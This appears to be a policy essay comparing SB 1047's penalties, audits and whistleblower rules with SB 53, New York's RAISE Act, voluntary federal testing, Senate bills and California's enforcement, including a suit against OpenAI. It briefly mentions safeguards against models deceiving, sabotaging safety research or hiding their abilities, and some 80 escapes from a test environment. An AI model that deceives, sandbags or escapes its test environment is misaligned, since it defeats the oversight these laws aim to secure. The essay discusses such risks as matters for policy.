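The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have let the Attorney General seek fines based on the cost of the computing power used to train a model, priced at average cloud rates. The limit was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one. If the computing power cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

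These fines applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This condition was much easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm. For example, if a developer's careless security had let a thief copy its model's weights, the state could have argued that the violation caused a theft of property, even if nobody had used the weights to hurt anyone.

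A company whose only failure was not publishing its protocol would not have faced a fine of this kind. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The bill would also have allowed the state to recover damages, punitive damages and legal costs. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

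Injunctions were the bill's main means of preventing harm, because a court could have ordered a developer not to release a dangerous model. But the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger in time, and the first signed statement might have arrived only after release. An employee might have been the best source of early warning. SB 1047 would have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the state about violations or unreasonable risks, and from retaliating against those who did. The protection would have extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on critical risks. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

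Under SB 1047, employees could have told California what their company had left out of its own account. No known term of the federal agreements gives testers a similar source of information.

The later state laws set smaller fines but allow them even when no harm has occurred. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation by a large frontier developer. Governor Hochul's office said New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

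| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to 10% of training compute cost | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to 30% of training compute cost | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million |
| Limits for a model costing $100 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million each time | $1 million, then $3 million |
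| Must harm or imminent danger follow? | Yes | No | No |

Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. The fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major launch, though the bad publicity might. But SB 53 allows a fine for a broken promise before anyone is harmed, whereas SB 1047 would have relied on court orders in such cases. A law could have covered both situations by combining SB 53's modest fines for paperwork violations with SB 1047's larger fines for harm.

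### What testers can get by cooperation

The best argument for voluntary testing is that a company may show a trusted partner more than it would show a regulator. A law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require its engineers to explain which prompts and tools bring out the model's full abilities. The federal testers who struggled with o1's tool use in 2024 had good reason to want that help. But a company that expected the results to reach a prosecutor might have its lawyers approve every answer its engineers give.

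CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that cooperation produced real access. But SB 1047's audit rules showed that confidentiality and legal force are compatible. Lawmakers could design a testing duty the same way, with a legal right of access and strict limits on who sees the results.

Voluntary programmes can also change their methods quickly. Testers have had to replace outdated hacking challenges as models improve, and they can do so without asking a legislature. A law that required access but left the methods to the testers would keep this advantage.

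Supporters of cooperation can also point out that companies joined without being forced to. But the programme took 20 months to grow from two companies to five, and throughout that time the US government had no announced agreement with some of the leading developers.

The timing also makes it hard to tell how voluntary these decisions were. The first two agreements became public on the day SB 1047 cleared the legislature. The next three came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering more oversight, possibly including clearance of new models before release, according to Axios. This does not prove that the companies signed to avoid regulation. NIST had been preparing for such agreements well before SB 1047 passed, and the companies could gain useful feedback from the tests. But in both cases they signed when binding rules looked possible, so their participation is weak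 evidence of what they would do without the threat of legislation.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The 2023 White House commitments have been in place longer than the testing agreements, and outsiders have tried to measure how well companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

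A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only public information and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But the public could not tell a company that kept this promise quietly from one that ignored it. SB 1047's annual audits would have addressed this problem directly, since they covered security.

The September 2026 accord again relies on promises. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

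### The request about Britain's institute

Voluntary testing can change quickly, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British AI Security Institute before release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House made the request to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The headline reason in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies".

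Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the British institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. By 11 October, the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

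A request with no legal force was enough to interrupt British testers' access to the models, though they had done much of the published work in 2024, including the private hacking challenges. The companies had no duty to let the British institute test their models, so they broke no rule by agreeing. The restriction seems to have lasted only a few weeks, and a government may reasonably want to check for security problems before a powerful model goes abroad.

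SB 1047 would not have protected the British tests either, because it gave no outside government a right to test. But it would have required the developer to carry out its own assessment whether or not the British tests went ahead.

The Straits Times adds that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents involving their models. The article mentions no statute or penalty to support this demand. A company wanting to stay on good terms with the White House might comply anyway, but a court would need a legal basis to enforce the demand.

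### An institute close to the White House

The federal testing body has changed direction with each administration. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, his administration was targeting the US AISI in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). The institute's staff had not been invited to a recent summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

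The body survived and later signed up more companies, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct it, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

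In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the body, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the body six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

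Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). Critics feared that officials might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more influence, and perhaps more money.

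Nothing in the AP's account shows that anyone changed a test result, and the two officials spoke anonymously. But the public would struggle to detect such a change. In November, after the reported pause in June, the AP found that the body had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. If the body does not publish its methods and results, outsiders have to trust its independence, and the new reporting lines make it harder to do so.

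Federal testing also has a funding problem. The AP puts the budget of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million, as much as CAISI's annual budget.

The AP contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The comparison shows that one agency can test products, publish the results and have legal authority over the manufacturers. It does not show that the government could write equally precise standards for AI models, because car safety is much easier to measure than AI safety.

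California's arrangements would also have been exposed to politics. Under SB 1047, the governor would have appointed five of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models, with state Senate confirmation. Whoever appointed a member could have removed them at will, so a hostile governor could have replaced a majority of the board that approved the state's computing thresholds and audit rules. But a governor would have needed the legislature to remove the developers' duties, whereas a federal administration can change the terms of voluntary agreements without Congress.

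### Proposals for mandatory review in the Senate

Some senators have tried to give federal testing legal force. In December 2024, a bipartisan group that included Mitt Romney and Jack Reed introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment. The bill expired about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

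In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban them from deploying a system unless they complied. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. After ten days, a developer would owe at least as much as SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation involving a $100 million model, without anyone having to show harm.

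The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The newer Senate proposal, which would let the government block some unsafe models, still had no published text in September.

These bills show that mandatory federal testing has had support in both parties. They also weaken the case Kwon and Altman made in 2024 for waiting for national action. A state can reasonably wait a year or two for Congress to prepare a law, but after several failed or stalled attempts, waiting means relying on whatever companies and the current administration agree to do.

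### California's enforcement record

A law's force also depends on officials enforcing it, and California's record since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 is mixed. The first prominent accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

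OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, according to Fortune (2026).

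Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, the case depends on what OpenAI had promised. SB 1047 would have required a protocol that outsiders could check. This would have made it harder for a developer to rely on unclear wording, though it would not have prevented every such dispute. No public penalty appears to have followed the complaint.

The summer's breaches did not lead to an SB 53 case either, at least not immediately. Cal OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when the state passed it. The law was written for future dangers, and the serious incident that followed fell below its thresholds.

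Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws. While investigating OpenAI, his department monitored the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

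The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the remedies Bonta wants include court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 or so escapes as one violation per defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted differently, such as by each misleading statement.

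SB 1047 might have allowed a much larger claim. Hugging Face said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. If the state could prove that OpenAI had breached a duty under the bill, and that the breach had harmed property or caused it to be misappropriated, the fine could have reached 10% of the model's training cost. But Bonta did not need SB 1047 to investigate or sue, and the bill expressly left other laws in place. California still had some legal force over AI developers after the veto, but it lacked clear duties setting out in advance what OpenAI had to do to test its agents safely.

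Some people involved think SB 1047 would have made a difference. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it would have helped California start mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent loss of control. Wiener said events had proved the bill's critics wrong, though he was running for Congress and had received donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

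Their case is plausible but hard to prove, because SB 1047 set no date within 2026 for a developer's first audit. An auditor might have examined OpenAI's test environment in the spring and found the weakness, or might not have started until the autumn. Newsom's office has defended the veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said the state had designed to be updated as threats evolve.

Whichever law it enforces, California needs people who can judge a technical account of an AI system. Cal OES, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, must now assess incident reports and confidential risk summaries from leading AI companies. It has begun to hire from the field, and one of the 13 writers of the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now works there. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for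 these specialists with the companies it oversees.
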